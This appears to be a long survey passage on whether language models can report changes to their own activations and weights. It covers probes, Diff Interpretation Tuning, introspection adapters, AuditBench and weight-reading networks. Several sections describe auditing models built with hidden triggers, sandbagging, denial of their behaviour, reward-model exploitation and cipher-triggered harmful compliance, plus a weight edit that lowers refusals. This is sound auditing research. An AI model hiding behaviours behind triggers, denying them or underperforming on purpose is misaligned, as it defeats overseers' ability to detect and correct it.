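In August 2026, Ferrara tested whether eight open models with 0.5 billion to 15 billion parameters could detect changes to their activations, and found no usable ability in more than 78,000 measurements. The models worked on ordinary benchmark questions, and the changes, such as zeroing a vector, did not correspond to named concepts.

The main AUROC of about 0.5007 comes from 11,216 pairs of altered and sham runs on two of the models, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. Ferrara calculates that any advantage over guessing is smaller than 0.15 percentage points. Even the sign of that advantage is unreliable, because counting unreadable answers as "no" makes it negative. Qwen reported no change in essentially every readable answer, while Mistral nearly always reported one.

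The evidence for the other six models is much thinner. The comparison of all eight models has only 508 pairs, and two of the models contributed just 10 and 12 pairs. A separate set of tests covered more kinds of change and six layers, but only in Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. The detection AUROC in those tests was 0.5036. Only Qwen2.5-7B had a properly matched random control.

The activations nevertheless contained information about the change. A linear probe at the altered layer distinguished altered from sham runs with 95.8% accuracy in Qwen2.5-7B and 75.0% in Mistral-7B (chance is 50%). At the later layers that Ferrara tested, the probes made no errors on the 48 held-out examples. The test could also register a correct report. Ferrara fine-tuned a copy of Qwen2.5-7B to report when part of its activations had been replaced by a random vector, and it made no mistakes on 100 new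 vectors and 100 sham runs (AUROC of about 1.0). A model can therefore learn to report such changes, although this one may have learned only to recognise one kind of disturbance.

The original Qwen2.5-7B's stated confidence carried some information about whether a run had been altered, though its answers carried none. It said "no change" in all 94 readable altered runs and all 96 readable sham runs, giving an AUROC of 0.5. Its average confidence in that answer was 0.620 after a change and 0.858 after a sham, and using confidence alone to tell the runs apart gives an AUROC of 0.647. This was the largest of eight such results, and Ferrara did not correct for selecting it, but its confidence interval, 0.572 to 0.723, is well above chance. Because the comparison is with sham runs, the drop in confidence might reflect general damage as much as sensitivity to the particular change, but a developer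 could still learn something from it that they could not learn from the answers.

### Why other small models succeed

Model size alone can't explain Ferrara's result, because models of similar size succeed on other tests. In the ten-word task, Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B named the altered word in 54%, 44% and 66% of altered runs on average, compared with 10% for guessing. They correctly answered "none" in 89%, 63% and 88% of untouched runs. Llama-3.1-8B was also one of Ferrara's eight models. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, got a higher score by asking OLMo 3 32B which of nine sentences they had altered.

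The table compares these tests with Ferrara's and Macar's.

| Study | Question | Can the model answer that nothing changed? | Choice of layer and strength | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ferrara | Did the computation change? | Yes | One layer in the main tests, several strengths for two models | AUROC about 0.5 |
| Macar and colleagues | Is there an injected thought, and what is it? | Yes | Best setting for Gemma3-27B | Moderate detection, no false alarms |
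| *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* | Which of ten words changed? | Yes | Best setting on separate calibration examples | 44% to 66% correct location |
| Rubin and colleagues | Which of nine sentences changed? | No | Best setting after a wide search | 89.6% correct location |

Results depend heavily on the experimental settings. In the released pretrained model, Rubin and colleagues got 89.6% when they added a vector at the first layer but 37.7% when they added one six layers later at the same relative strength. The ten-word task used the best layer and strength for each model, and only the 300 concepts that the models located most accurately in preliminary runs, so its rates show what is possible under good conditions. Ferrara tested layers from 8 to 31, so an unlucky choice of a single layer can't be the whole explanation.

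The kind of change may matter less. Rubin and colleagues cite work by Damiano Fornasiere and others, who found that OLMo models learn during pretraining to locate both dropout, which sets randomly chosen activations to zero, and random noise. Models can therefore report some disturbances that carry no concept, so the absence of named concepts from Ferrara's changes is not enough to explain the null result.

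The form of the answer may also explain why Ferrara's and Rubin's results differ. Ferrara required every model to reply in a fixed data format. When Macar and colleagues required a "Detection: Yes/No" format, detection fell in Gemma3-27B, although not in the much larger Qwen3-235B. Ferrara's yes-or-no question also lets a model's default answer hide any effect of the change, as seems to have happened in Qwen2.5-7B. Rubin's question has no such default, because the model must name one of the nine sentences and only has to favour the right one slightly.

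This would also explain an apparent conflict over pretraining. Macar and colleagues found that pretrained models cannot distinguish runs with injections from untouched runs, whereas Rubin's pretrained OLMo usually locates an altered sentence. Rubin's task is less demanding because there is always a change to locate. The model never has to report that nothing changed or avoid a false alarm, an ability that preference training seems to provide.

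### Separate routes for whether and where

The ten-word task does allow the answer "none", so its researchers could study both how a model decides whether to name a position and how it decides which one to name. They copied the outputs of attention heads between runs with and without an injection. In each model, a group of 32 heads in the middle layers, which they call gate heads, affected whether the model named any position. These made up 3% to 4% of all heads. One or two router heads in a later layer helped determine which position the model named.

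In one experiment, researchers combined the gate heads' outputs from a run with an injection at one word and the router heads' outputs from a run with an injection at another. The models named the injection's position from the router heads' run in 38% to 40% of trials and its position from the gate heads' run in 3% to 5%. But when the gate heads had their normal outputs, the models usually named no position, even with the router heads' information. A model can therefore have information about where a change was and still report that there was none.

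The study also explains why models detect some concepts better than others. With a key vector Kₜ at position t and a query vector q at the position where the answer forms, an attention head's score for position t is

sₜ = Kₜ·q / √d,

where d is the length of the two vectors. An injection changes the key by some amount ΔKₜ, and the main part of the resulting change in the score is ΔKₜ·q / √d. A large ΔKₜ therefore has little effect if it points in a direction that the query ignores. For concepts that the models located well, the main component of the change in the keys was only 1.08 to 1.22 times as large as for other concepts. Its match with the query was 1.20 to 1.80 times as strong. Random vectors of the same length as the concept vectors left accuracy below chance.

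These findings count against the simple rule that Singh and colleagues imagined, in which a model reports tampering whenever its activation vector is unusually long, because the models respond to some directions much more than others. The findings don't rule out a more elaborate detector that uses the directions without representing the state as the model's own.

The mechanism resembles the one Macar and colleagues found in having a stage that controls whether the model reports anything. However, the gates Macar and colleagues found are features that promote "No", while the gate heads are attention heads. The two accounts may describe different steps. In the ten-word task, the injection is at an earlier word, so attention has to carry its effects to the place where the model answers. The researchers did not study what the perceptrons do with the signal once it arrives.

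### What a successful probe implies

Ferrara concludes that the failure lies between the internal state and the verbal report. The probe results support this, but Rubin and colleagues show that a probe can succeed even on a model with little training. After OLMo 3 32B had trained on 8.4 billion tokens, a small fraction of its pretraining, a probe could locate the altered sentence 98.3% of the time. The model's own answers were correct 11.1% of the time, the rate expected from guessing. By the end of pretraining, the probe's accuracy had risen only slightly, to 99.1%, while the model's had risen to 89.6%.

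The probe reached 37.2% accuracy even before training, when the model's weights were random. A further test used three untrained networks and included no instructions or question. A probe still located a strong disturbance 31.5% of the time just after the list of sentences and 21.5% of the time 256 tokens later. In runs without a disturbance, it scored about 11%.

Attention mixes information from earlier positions into later ones whatever the weights are, so a large disturbance tends to leave a trace. A trace is therefore not evidence that a model has learned anything about its own states. Locating a strong disturbance is also a modest achievement, because the model only has to learn to use a signal that the architecture already provides. Rubin and colleagues add that a model's answer may not depend on the same features as the probe.

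### Activations that nobody has altered

A developer would usually want reports about a model's normal activations. The label-prediction experiment by Li Ji-An and colleagues (2025) is weaker evidence that models can give such reports than it first seemed, because Singh and colleagues matched some of its results with a classifier that saw only the input.

Singh and colleagues found the same problem in a study by Noam Steinmetz Yalon and others, which examined conflicts between what a model has learned and the information in its prompt. For example, the model has learned that the capital of France is Paris, but the prompt contains evidence that it is Rome. Steinmetz Yalon's team calculated from the activations how strongly the model represented each answer, divided the results into three levels, and asked the model to predict the level. Singh and colleagues trained a classifier on only the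 input vectors for two names, such as "France" and "Rome".

| Correct predictions of strength | Llama-3-70B | Classifier for Llama | Gemma-3-27B | Classifier for Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned answer (Paris) | 46% | 50% | 48% | 57% |
| Answer in the prompt (Rome) | 54% | 55% | 42% | 50% |

The classifier's input didn't include the false evidence, so the classifier couldn't have detected the conflict. It may have relied on how common the names are. A model could do the same, so these tests don't even establish that the model detects anything about its own activations.

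Ji-An and colleagues also reported that models can control their activations. Their models saw sentences labeled by a probe of the models' activations, for example one for morality, and then had to write a sentence that matched a given label. As Aoki and colleagues point out, a model can do this by writing about a kind act, which changes the activations because it changes the text. In their September 2026 neurofeedback study, they fixed the text to prevent this and found no reliable control. They also asked the model after each turn whether the sentence was positive or negative. In the main sentiment test, "positive" answers became more common whatever the score rewarded. These self-reports drifted along with the probe's output, but neither followed the goal.

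Lindsey had better results with a different kind of control. When a model was told to write a given sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums", its activations moved towards the vector for that word. They moved less when the model was told not to think about the word, but were still above the baseline. This is compatible with Aoki's result. Lindsey's prompt contained the word, which attention could carry forward while the model wrote, whereas Aoki's models had only a score to help them discover which internal property to change.

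One of Lindsey's experiments used a question closer to one a user might ask. The researchers inserted the word "bread" into a model's reply, where it made no sense, and asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model normally called it an accident, but if they had also injected a "bread" vector into the activations before the inserted word, the model tended to accept the word as intentional. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 showed this effect most strongly.

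The text was the same with and without the injected vector, so the difference in the model's answers must have come from its activations. The model may have checked something like an earlier intention, or it may only have judged whether "bread" fitted what came before, with the vector making it fit better. Injections affected this judgment most at an earlier layer than the one where the model best detected injected thoughts, which suggests that the two abilities use different mechanisms. The judgment was also easy to manipulate, since the injection led the model to accept responsibility for a word that the researchers had written.

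## What models can report about their weights

A report about a model's weights should be true regardless of the prompt. Researchers usually test such reports by fine-tuning a model and asking it what the training changed. They nearly always ask about behaviour, such as which topic the model now favours, because they know which behaviour they trained in. The prompt gives no clue to the answer, so a model that does better than chance must be using the weight change in some way.

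### Reports without special training

In January 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that a fine-tuned model can describe a behaviour it learned only from examples. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, studied three of the same settings in open models. A model learns to prefer a large but uncertain reward to a smaller guaranteed one, to write insecure code, or to play Make Me Say, a game in which it has to get the other player to say a target word, such as "ring", without using the word or revealing its aim. The researchers don't train the models to describe these behaviours. They ask questions such as "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?" and count the answers that match the training.

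A very small weight change was enough. Bozoukov and colleagues trained a rank-1 adapter on one weight matrix in one layer. Such an adapter consists of two vectors, a and b. Apart from a scaling factor, it changes the matrix's output from Wh to

Wh + (a·h)b.

The vector b sets the direction the adapter pushes the activations, and the number a·h sets how strongly it pushes them for the current input. The models described themselves correctly in 100% of answers about risk, 85% about insecure code, and 66% and 56% for two target words in the game. Models with rank-32 adapters on every layer did so in 100%, 82%, 72% and 68% of answers, respectively.

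The researchers then removed the adapter and instead added one fixed vector to the activations. The best vectors gave 100%, 87%, 66% and 61%. The model had its original weights again, so there was no weight change to detect, and the change in activations was sufficient. Some of the answers may also require no self-observation, since a vector that makes a model choose risk could make it more likely to write the word "risk", as in Lindsey's "love" example. The vectors also don't seem to activate a general ability to describe oneself. Those for risk and insecure code pointed in nearly unrelated directions, and a vector from one setting produced matching reports in the other only 10% to 22% of the time.

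Developers would most like to ask a model about behaviours that appear only after a trigger, but its unaided reports are much less reliable in these cases. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, cite earlier work that found models' ability to report such behaviours severely limited.

### Diff Interpretation Tuning

*Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (Goel, Kim and colleagues, October 2025) introduced Diff Interpretation Tuning, a way to train models to give these reports. The name comes from "diff", the programmer's word for the difference between two versions of a file.

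The method starts with a base model, M, and a long list of topics. For each topic, another language model writes answers to ordinary questions in the persona of a fan, for example of Harry Potter. The researchers fine-tune a copy of M on these answers, which gives them a copy, Mᵢ, whose change they can describe in a word or two, yᵢ. After making thousands of copies, they train a single further adapter, A. At each step they attach A to some of the copies, ask "What topic have you been trained on?" and adjust A to make the right answers more probable. The copies themselves stay frozen. Training therefore minimises the average over all copies of

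−log P(yᵢ | q, Mᵢ ⊕ A),

where q is the question and ⊕ means adding the adapter's weights to the model's. The researchers then attach A to copies that played no part in its training.

In the main experiment, each copy mentioned its topic only if the user's message began with a trigger phrase such as "Your SEP code is 432". Goel and colleagues drew the three digits at random for each copy. After any other code, the copy answered like a normal assistant. They made 4,760 copies, used 4,660 to train the adapter and kept 100 for testing. A copy of Qwen3-4B took about 29 seconds to train and cost less than two cents.

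A language model rated how close each reported topic was to the real one, from 1 to 5. The table gives the average ratings for Qwen3-4B. In the first four rows, another model, o4-mini, guessed the topic from the copy's replies.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Ask the copy for its topic | 1.21 |
| Ask 20 ordinary questions | 1.38 |
| Ask for the topic, with the trigger | 3.28 |
| Ask 20 ordinary questions, with the trigger | 4.73 |
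| Attach the adapter and ask for the topic, without the trigger | 4.76 |

With the adapter, the copies revealed about as much as an investigator could learn by knowing the secret code and asking 20 questions. The adapter's scores ranged from 4.14 to 4.82 across five models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. It also scored 4.58 on a kind of trigger absent from its training, an invisible character at a random place in the message. Adapters trained on more copies scored much higher. On Qwen3-4B, the score was 2.32 with 36 training copies and 4.73 with 1,165. Adapters trained on rank-1 changes were less reliable when fine-tuning had altered all of a model's weights, scoring 4.58 on such copies of Gemma3-4B but only 2.75 on those of Qwen3-4B.

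Goel and colleagues point out that this design also avoids Millicent Li's criticism of activation explainers. Every copy receives the same question, so the text can't reveal which topic belongs to which copy.

However, the adapter learned to report only one kind of content, rather than weight changes in general. In a second experiment, the researchers fine-tuned each copy on 100 news stories about one event, without showing it the headline from which they had generated the stories. An adapter trained to report the headline scored 4.22 on Qwen3-4B. A simpler method, in which o4-mini summarised a story that the copy had written, scored 3.65. When the researchers swapped the adapters, the topic adapter scored 1.25 on the news copies and the news adapter scored 1.22 on the topic copies. Direct questioning scored 1.00 and 1.21, respectively. Goel and colleagues attribute this failure to generalise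 to the small, uniform training sets and expect larger ones to help.

### The trigger test

Goel and colleagues also trained adapters on the same copies to report the three secret digits instead of the topic. The adapters got none of 100 right in each of the five models. Random guessing would be right once in a thousand tries on average, so no correct answers in 500 tries is consistent with guessing.

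Goel and colleagues suggest that finding a trigger may be inherently harder than finding the behaviour it sets off. They compare the problem to a short program that computes a hash of its input, a value that is easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse. The program returns "yes" if the hash equals a stored value and "no" otherwise. Someone reading the program can see that it sometimes returns "yes" but can't read off the input that makes it do so. Goel and colleagues call this explanation somewhat speculative.

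The analogy probably exaggerates the difficulty, since there are only 1,000 possible codes. An investigator who knew the format could try them all and watch for a copy that started talking about basketball. A single forward pass, however, may be unable to try all 1,000.

The formula for a rank-1 adapter suggests another reason for the failure. The fine-tuned change adds (a·h)b to the activations. If the self-report adapter can shift h so that a·h is not close to zero, the vector b enters the activations and helps produce talk of the hidden topic. The vector a helps determine which inputs set off the change, but it affects the activations only through the single number a·h. This explanation is simplified, because the copies had such adapters throughout the network and a trigger detector may involve several of them. Still, it fits the fact that the topic was easy to report and the trigger was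 not.

### Introspection adapters

In *Introspection Adapters* (April 2026), Shenoy, Yang and colleagues made three changes to the method to help it transfer. They used larger models, mainly Llama-3.3-70B. They trained on a much more varied collection of nearly 700 fine-tuned models in eight categories. Some gave dangerous advice in a particular role, some hid a skill unless the user supplied a password, and some had a harmless quirk such as mentioning tidal pools. Finally, they added a round of direct preference optimisation, which rewarded accurate reports over invented ones. They consider model size the most important of the three changes.

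The introspection adapter was tested on AuditBench, a set of 56 models that each have one of 14 worrying behaviours, such as secretly promoting a country's interests. The models were also trained to deny the behaviour. An AI agent investigates each model using a tool, makes ten guesses, and succeeds if any of them is right. With the adapter, it succeeded 59% of the time. The next-best method, which uses only the model's text, reached 53%, and the best tool that examines a model's internals reached 44%. These figures depend on the agent as well as the reports it receives. The adapter's reports alone named the right behaviour at least once for 50 of the 56 models.

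The adapter helped larger models more. In the Qwen3 family, the rate of correct reports on new behaviours from the training categories rose from 37.7% at 0.6 billion parameters to 77.3% at 14 billion. Without the adapter, the rate stayed below 10% at every size. Training on more categories also helped, but had a limited effect on unfamiliar models. As the number of training categories for Qwen3-14B increased from one to seven, the rate of correct reports on behaviours from those categories rose from 20.5% to 64.4%. On AuditBench, the rate rose from 1.9% with one category to 10.0% with five, then levelled off.

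A harder test used a model that other researchers had trained to exploit the biases of reward models, the systems that score replies during training. The model had 52 habits that served this hidden objective. With the adapter attached, it reported 16 of them across 100 questions, compared with 2 without it. One of the 16 was a habit the model had picked up by generalising from the others. It never reported the objective itself. Shenoy and colleagues note that the adapter had been trained to report only one behaviour per model, not to find what many habits have in common.

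The adapter also partly succeeded on models that comply with harmful requests if the user writes them in a cipher. A procedure that grouped and ranked the adapter's reports identified this compliance in 57.8% of attempts, but no report mentioned the cipher. As in the trigger test, the reports revealed something about the model's output but little about the input that produces it. Shenoy and colleagues think the reports omitted the cipher because its name appeared only in users' messages during fine-tuning, so the model never learned to write it.

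Shenoy and colleagues also tested whether an adapter can report behaviour that fine-tuning did not add. They made all their training copies from two AuditBench models, so every copy already had the AuditBench behaviour and no training label mentioned it. The adapters still reported it in 8% and 10% of answers, compared with 22% and 26% when the behaviour was added after the adapter's training. Direct questioning had never revealed it. An adapter can therefore describe more than the latest change to a model, though much less reliably.

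### Invented reports and memorised models

The main weakness of introspection adapters is false positives. Shenoy and colleagues found that an adapter attached to a model with none of the behaviours seen in training often reports one of them anyway. Even when a report is broadly right, its details can come from the adapter's training. The UK AI Security Institute had built two models that deliberately underperform. With the adapter, they claimed to underperform in 33.0% of answers, compared with 15.8% for other misaligned models, but they typically said that they needed a password, as the models in the adapter's training set did. Shenoy and colleagues don't treat the result as conclusive because they had no harmless models for comparison.

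An independent test in July 2026 found large differences between similar cases. Kutsyk and Zieliński applied an introspection adapter to eight fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-14B, seven with a hidden behaviour and one without. They asked 100 questions, took five answers to each, and measured the share of questions with at least one correct answer. The share was 100% for a model that adds French phrases to its English replies but zero for one that switches entirely to French, and at least 99% of the second model's answers confidently described some other behaviour. Changing the settings used to fine-tune the first model also reduced the adapter's success from nearly perfect to almost nothing.

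Memorisation may explain part of this. The adapter scored 100% on two of the behaviours, and both were in its training set when Kutsyk and Zieliński reconstructed the default split of the published data. They could not confirm that the released adapter used this split. Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé (2026), in *WaXup*, found more direct evidence of memorisation. In their tests, an adapter trained with the ordinary method learned to recognise its training models. Its training loss fell below 0.01 within 300 steps, while its performance on AuditBench peaked early and then fell slightly.

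Their remedy is to create new training models by averaging pairs of old ones,

λθᵢ + (1 − λ)θⱼ,

where λ is a random number between 0 and 1. Models fine-tuned from the same original usually behave somewhat like both parents when averaged, so the researchers can combine the two descriptions to make a label. With averaged models as three-quarters of the training examples, correct reports on AuditBench rose by 4.7 percentage points. The gains in their other tests were generally larger when the new models differed from the training models, for example in adapter rank. This suggests that the averaging helps adapters learn something more general than a list of familiar models.

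As a different remedy, Kutsyk and Zieliński trained a separate reporting adapter for each model under investigation. Their method records the model's activations on prompts from its own fine-tuning data, subtracts its activations on neutral prompts, and averages the differences to obtain a direction. It then trains the adapter to keep the activations close to that direction while the model answers questions about itself. On average across the eight models, 66% of questions received a correct answer, compared with 39% for the introspection adapter. Invented behaviours fell from 59% to 29% of all answers. However, the method requires the fine-tuning data, so an investigator could often learn much of the same by reading it.

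One of their experiments does suggest that the reports depend on what the model has learned. They saved five copies of the French-switching model during its training. Up to the point where it had only partly learned to switch after its trigger, the model reported correctly on at most 8% of questions. Once it switched reliably, it reported correctly on more than half. All five copies came from training on the same data, so a report that merely repeated the data should have appeared earlier. But the model could also have developed the behaviour and some stored description of it together, the same difficulty that Plunkett and colleagues faced with their models' learned preferences.

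### Imprint Reader

*Imprint Reader* (Chen, Lin and Shao, September 2026) set a stricter test. A model had to state a specific fact or behaviour that another copy of the model had learned, using only the weight change and without inventing an answer when there was none.

For each fact or behaviour, they fine-tuned a temporary copy of Qwen3-14B on eight questions and answers and kept only the weight difference, Δθ. They excluded cases in which the training had not worked. For facts, this meant that the original model could not answer the question and the fine-tuned copy could. They then "mounted" the difference on a second model, the Reader, by adding it to the Reader's own weights:

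θ_R + Δθ.

The Reader also started as Qwen3-14B, so each entry of Δθ corresponds to an entry of θ_R. With the difference in place, the researchers asked the Reader what had changed and compared its answer with the right one. They then removed the difference and adjusted the Reader. All of the Reader's weights could change, whereas Diff Interpretation Tuning trains a small adapter.

The prompt might ask the Reader to summarise the knowledge change it has just experienced. The researchers choose it independently of the item, a condition they write as

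I(M; K) = 0,

where M is the prompt, K is the fact or behaviour and I is mutual information, a measure of how much one reveals about the other. The Reader gets no hint that the item concerns, say, chemistry. In a quarter of the training episodes, the researchers mounted either an empty difference, with zeros throughout, or random numbers. The right response was then to make no claim about a specific fact or behaviour.

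In tests on 100 new facts and 100 new behaviours, the Reader gave 100 replies for each. At least one reply was right for 2% of the facts and 16% of the behaviours. The judge required the complete statement with any necessary qualifications, so a reply with the right subject but a wrong detail failed. But even when a reply was right, an investigator who didn't know the answer would have to find it among the 100.

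These results are weaker than the score of 4.76 out of 5, but the tasks are very different. Naming a topic takes a word or two, and the judge gave partial credit for near misses. The Reader had to reconstruct each fact as a whole proposition, and the facts came from sources such as research-level science questions.

A further test shows that some information about the particular item does reach the Reader's predictions, but usually too little for it to write the description unprompted. The researchers measured the probability the Reader assigned to the correct description with the matching weight difference mounted, with the difference for another item of the same kind, and with none. The average loss per token was 0.1255 lower with the matching difference than with the other item's, which makes each token of the correct description about 13% more probable on average. Mounting another item's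 difference also lowered the loss a little compared with mounting none.

Chen and colleagues used this faint signal to change how often a model refuses harmful requests. They gave the Reader a sentence saying that it had learned to refuse dangerous requests, calculated which weights most affected the probability of that sentence, and used the result to choose 0.5% of the rows of weights in the original Qwen3-14B to set to zero. The refusal rate for harmful requests rose from 57.9% to 64.1%. When the sentence said the opposite, the rate fell to 55.4%. The same calculation on the original model, instead of the Reader, did not separate the aim of raising refusals from that of lowering them. Training had thus linked descriptions of behaviour to particular weights, but the researchers identified those weights by calculation, not from the Reader's own reports.

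### Weights that act on the answer

In all these methods, the model computes with the changed weights but never receives them as something to read. Suppose a certain weight in the base model is 3, fine-tuning adds 1 and the self-report adapter adds 0.5. The model multiplies by 4.5, and nothing in its computation records which part came from where. Goel and colleagues describe the same fact in an appendix. For a fine-tuned change δ,

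(M ⊕ A) ⊕ δ = (M ⊕ δ) ⊕ A.

Adding the weight update δ to an interpreter, M ⊕ A, gives the same sum as adding the adapter A to a fine-tuned model, M ⊕ δ, so that it describes itself. The arithmetic therefore doesn't determine whether one model is reading another or a model is introspecting.

It also means that δ can affect the report only through the activations it produces while the model processes the question. Goel and colleagues concede that their method may be teaching models to interpret activations, and they leave open whether it mainly does that or teaches them to interpret weights. The results with fixed vectors point towards activations. When Shenoy and colleagues replaced the introspection adapter for Qwen3-14B with a single vector, added at layer 20 for every input, the model reported correctly 2.38 times as often as it did without any adapter. Because the vector is constant,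 it can't give the model access to its weights, only make it more inclined to report what its activations already contain. A rank-1 adapter on one layer achieved 68.9% of the full adapter's performance. Shenoy and colleagues conclude that introspection adapters mostly bring out an ability the models already have. Kutsyk and Zieliński's method works on the activations by design.

The information still comes from the weights, since nothing else distinguishes one of Goel's copies from another. But the reports are about behaviour and belong in the behaviour column of the earlier table of subjects and sources. None of these experiments asked a model which of its layers fine-tuning had changed most, or how the trigger detector works, so they provide little evidence about weight introspection as Naphade and colleagues define it. Shenoy and colleagues don't claim to have produced introspection in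 Binder's sense, because they didn't test whether another model with the same training data could give the same descriptions.

### Networks that take weights as input

A separate line of research does give a network weights as input. In *Weight Oracles*, Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) split the weight matrices of a small target network into rows and convert each row into a vector like those that normally represent words. They label each vector with the matrix it came from and give them all to Qwen2.5-3B along with a question. Attention can then compare the weights with one another.

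Access to the weights did not by itself enable the model to compute with them. Kabra and colleagues first trained the model to predict a target network's output for a given input. When it had to simulate a whole perceptron step in a single forward pass, its accuracy stayed at 45%. Using only the step's input vector and ignoring the weights gives 45.1%, so the model had found a shortcut. The researchers then split the target's computation into five passes of the language model, one for each multiplication by weights, and used ordinary code for the remaining operations. Accuracy on new networks rose to 99%.

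They next trained a version to answer questions about faults in a network, such as dead neurons, without showing it any network with a backdoor. It could still tell networks with a standard kind of backdoor from clean ones, with an AUROC of 0.93. On a mixture of four kinds, some built to escape detection, its AUROC was 0.81. When it caught 94% of the standard backdoors, it also flagged 20% of clean networks. The target networks had only about 2,000 parameters, and the number of vectors to read grows with the number of weights, so the method can't yet handle a full language model.

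One way round this is to read only the change that fine-tuning made to the weights. The model card for *LoRAcle* describes a system that compresses this change into a set of vectors and inserts them into the activations of a language model, which is then prompted to say what the fine-tuned model learned. The fine-tuned model itself is never run. *LoRAcles* reports that such readers, trained on as many as 100,000 adapters, achieve the best results so far on AuditBench. They are also the first tool with more than trivial success at naming meaningful triggers, such as a type of request. An outside reader may do better here because it can receive both vectors of a rank-1 change, including a, which determines when the change takes effect. This doesn't overturn Goel's result, because identifying arbitrary digits is a different problem from identifying meaningful triggers. The readers also report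 behaviours that the fine-tuned model doesn't have, and they reveal only the most prominent changes.

A network that takes an adapter's two matrices as input also has a rescaling problem, because doubling one matrix and halving the other changes the input but not the resulting weight update. *W2T* (Han, Neri and colleagues, 2026) solves this by converting all equivalent pairs to the same standard form before a network processes them. A model that describes its own fine-tuning doesn't have this problem, because it computes only with the product of the two matrices.

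Most of these readers are specialists. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) points out that a fine-tuned reader's success is not evidence that a general-purpose model can reason about weights. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026) describes an approach in which ordinary software does most of the reading. A program works out which words a weight change affects most and prints them in tables on a single page, which a language model then reviews. For example, a row might show that the change makes "invalid" more likely where the model is about to write "test".

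### A network that outputs its own weights

Chang and Lipson (2018), in *Neural Network Quine*, trained a network to output its own weights as numbers. A quine is a computer program that prints its own source code. A network can't easily output all its weights at once, because its last layer alone normally has more weights than the network has outputs. For example, a last layer with 100 inputs and 10 outputs has 1,000 weights.

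Chang and Lipson therefore had the network output one weight at a time. The input is a coordinate, c, which identifies a weight, and the output should be that weight's value, θ_c. Training minimises

Σ (f_θ(c) − θ_c)²,

the sum of the squared errors over all the weights. The target moves during training, because each adjustment changes the numbers that the network has to report. Their network had 20,100 adjustable weights. A fixed set of random numbers connected the coordinates to the first layer, and the network did not have to report those.

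Ordinary training reduced the loss from 90.16 to 32.10. Chang and Lipson then replaced all the weights with the network's own predictions and trained it again. After ten rounds of this, the loss was 0.86, an average error of 0.0065 per weight, compared with 0.067 before training. Replacement without further training quickly drove every weight to zero, a perfect but useless solution, since a network of zeros always outputs zero. When training followed each replacement, the weights stayed about as large as those of a normal network.

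When the network had to recognise handwritten digits as well as report its weights, it reached 90.41% accuracy on the digits, compared with 96.33% for an identical network that only recognised digits. Its reports of its weights also got worse as it specialised in digits. *Self-Replicating Neural Programs* (2021) casts doubt on whether such networks truly replicate themselves, partly because they have to report their weights indirectly, one at a time.

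The quine shows that a network's outputs can closely match its weights without the network looking them up. Training found weights that agree with the function they compute. If someone changed one weight by hand, the network's answer for that coordinate would not tend to move to the new value.
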